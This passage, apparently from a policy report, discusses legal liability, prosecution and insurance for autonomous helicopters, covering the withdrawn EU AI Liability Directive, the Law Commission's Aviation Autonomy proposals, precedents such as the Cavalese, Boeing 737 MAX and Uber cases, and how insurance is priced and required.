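The directive does not, however, cover property used only for work, so a farmer could not use it to claim for a crushed barn. Claims also normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, but helicopters fly for decades. Someone injured in 2040 by an unmodified engine from 2027 would be too late to claim.

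### The directive the European Union withdrew

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove fault, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

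The withdrawal makes little difference to the walker, who doesn't have to prove that the operating organisation was at fault. It matters more when an autonomous system causes harm without hitting anyone. Suppose an air ambulance rejects a suitable landing field, as TALOS rejected several in the desert, and the patient waiting there dies. The family can't rely on the rules on ground damage, so they must prove either that there was a defect or that someone was negligent.

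The proposal may return in some form. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the proposal left, amid renewed calls for a law. But the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### The Law Commission's proposals

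The British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, to review the law on aircraft without pilots. The Commission's *Aviation Autonomy*, published on 20 May 2026, makes responsibility depend on whether anyone can intervene during the flight. Anyone who can change the aircraft's course counts as a remote pilot, even if software does all the flying. On commercial flights, the remote pilot should have the same responsibilities as the commander of a crewed aircraft.

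Some people in the industry wanted a new "flight supervisor" role for employees who oversee several aircraft. The Commission decided against it for now, because such a person could intervene and so would already be a remote pilot. This keeps the law clear about who is responsible, but it also means that someone watching a dozen helicopters could have a commander's duties for all of them. The Commission leaves the regulator to decide whether to allow this, and says it would need extra safeguards.

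If nobody can intervene, most of the pilot's responsibilities should move to the operating organisation. It could delegate tasks to ground staff, but would remain legally responsible for the safety of the whole operation. For the larger aircraft that need certification, this is the Commission's general view rather than a formal recommendation, because too much about them is still unknown.

For medium-risk drones, current law, like the European Union's, requires the operating organisation to allocate the remote pilot's duties, which makes little sense for tasks that only someone able to intervene could perform. The Commission firmly recommends requiring the organisation instead to use an aircraft that can perform those tasks itself. For instance, the aircraft must be able to avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft and to break off a flight that may endanger people.

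This is clearer than asking an employee to do the impossible, but it would still be difficult for a court to apply. An engine that recognises 99,999 people and lands on the next one is evidently able to avoid people, so the regulator would have to specify how reliable that ability must be. The Commission also wants to make flight data recorders compulsory on autonomous aircraft, which would help to show what the engine had detected.

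The Law Commission concludes that the existing strict liability rules on compensation will work for uncrewed aircraft. It expects more claims against manufacturers as automation increases, but leaves product liability to a separate review that it began in 2025. The government was due to give an interim response within six months of the report and a full one within a year.

### Discipline and prosecution

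People who are immune from a victim's claim can still be punished. A US commander could lose the command or face a court-martial for offenses such as dereliction of duty, hazarding an aircraft or, if someone died, involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors would need evidence of the commander's own misconduct, such as sending the helicopter outside its clearance limits. The civilian officials who accept risks are not normally subject to military law. Their employer can discipline or dismiss them, and a court can convict them of lying in official documents, but an honest misjudgment about risk is very unlikely to be a crime.

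Convictions are hard to obtain even when a person was at the controls. In February 1998 a Marine Corps jet flying below its permitted height cut the cable of a ski lift near Cavalese, Italy, killing 20 people. A court-martial acquitted the pilot, Captain Richard Ashby, of manslaughter. A second court-martial later convicted him of obstructing justice for helping get rid of a video from the flight, and sentenced him to six months in prison and dismissal from the Marine Corps.

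Prosecutors have also pursued people and companies accused of deceiving certifiers. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US government charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and the company agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to resolve the charge. The government also charged Mark Forkner, a former Boeing chief technical pilot, with misleading the FAA about the aircraft's flight control software, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. Given this precedent, anyone who hides a failed test from the official signing for a decision engine has more reason to worry than the official does.

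In Britain a company can commit a crime by failing to manage a danger. Flight Lieutenant Sean Cunningham of the Red Arrows, the Royal Air Force's display team, died in 2011 when his ejection seat fired on the ground and its parachute failed to open. The manufacturer, Martin-Baker, pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence for failing to pass on a warning about the seat, and a judge fined it £1.1 million in 2018. A duty holder could in principle be charged with gross negligence manslaughter, but to convict, a jury would have to find the conduct truly exceptionally bad.

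Breaking a British air safety rule can also be an offence under article 265 of the Air Navigation Order 2016. The article can make the operating organisation and the pilot liable for somebody else's breach, unless they show that they did not consent to it and took proper care. The Law Commission found the article needlessly complicated and unclear, particularly about defences, and recommended reforming it. Prosecutions are rare, but a remote pilot responsible for several helicopters has good reason to want the defences made clear.

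The most worrying precedent for supervisors is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors often charge the person nearest the accident first because that person's conduct is the easiest to prove.

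Fear of punishment can make accidents harder to understand. The US Navy therefore separates its safety investigations, in which witnesses can speak in confidence, from the legal investigations that support discipline and claims. After an accident involving a decision engine, the most important witnesses may be the maker's software engineers, whose employer is likely to be sued.

### What insurance can and cannot do

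The US government generally carries no insurance against accidents with its aircraft. Most court awards and settlements under the Federal Tort Claims Act come from the Judgment Fund, a standing Treasury account, not from the budget of the service at fault. The people running the programme that accepted the risk might therefore never notice the cost of paying the farmer. The government can also promise to indemnify a contractor against unusually hazardous risks, which would help a small software company but give it less financial reason to be careful.

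Commercial operating organisations have to buy insurance. Under European Regulation 785/2004, the minimum cover for injuries and damage on the ground depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off weight. An H-60 weighs about ten tonnes, so a civil version would need cover of 18 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $25 million. That would probably be enough to compensate one walker, but might not be if the helicopter crashed into a crowded market.

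People who responded to the Law Commission's consultation thought insurance requirements should depend on the risk of the operation rather than the weight of the aircraft. A light drone over a city can be more dangerous than a heavy helicopter over moorland. The Law Commission wants the government to consider this, along with one person piloting several aircraft, insurers' access to data, and war risk.

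The price of insurance would depend heavily on the data available. If an engine injures someone once in a million landings and each injury costs $10 million, the average cost is $10 per landing. But if an insurer knows only that the engine has made 100,000 landings without injuring anyone, the 95 per cent upper bound on the injury rate is about 3 in 100,000, or $300 per landing. The insurer might not charge that much, but it would want more than $10 until it had better evidence. The operating organisation would therefore pay regularly for its uncertainty about the injury rate, which a military programme doesn't have to do.

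Insurers can usually spread the risk of pilots' mistakes over a large fleet, but one flaw in shared software may affect every copy of a decision engine on the same day. Insurers can limit their total exposure to any one version, but this may make cover expensive just when an engine becomes popular.

Henderson Chambers' *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (2022) explains that, under a British Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim of a self-driving car accident directly, without proof that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Aviation similarly has strict liability for damage on the ground, but the victim claims against the owner or operating organisation, not directly against its insurer.

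Paying the victim first only postpones the argument about fault. Weightmans, a British law firm, expects further disputes with suppliers and producers. Insurers and companies would then have to work out whether the training data, the cameras, an update or the choice of field caused the accident. They have more time and money to do this than an injured walker does, but they would need contracts that give them access to the maker's records.
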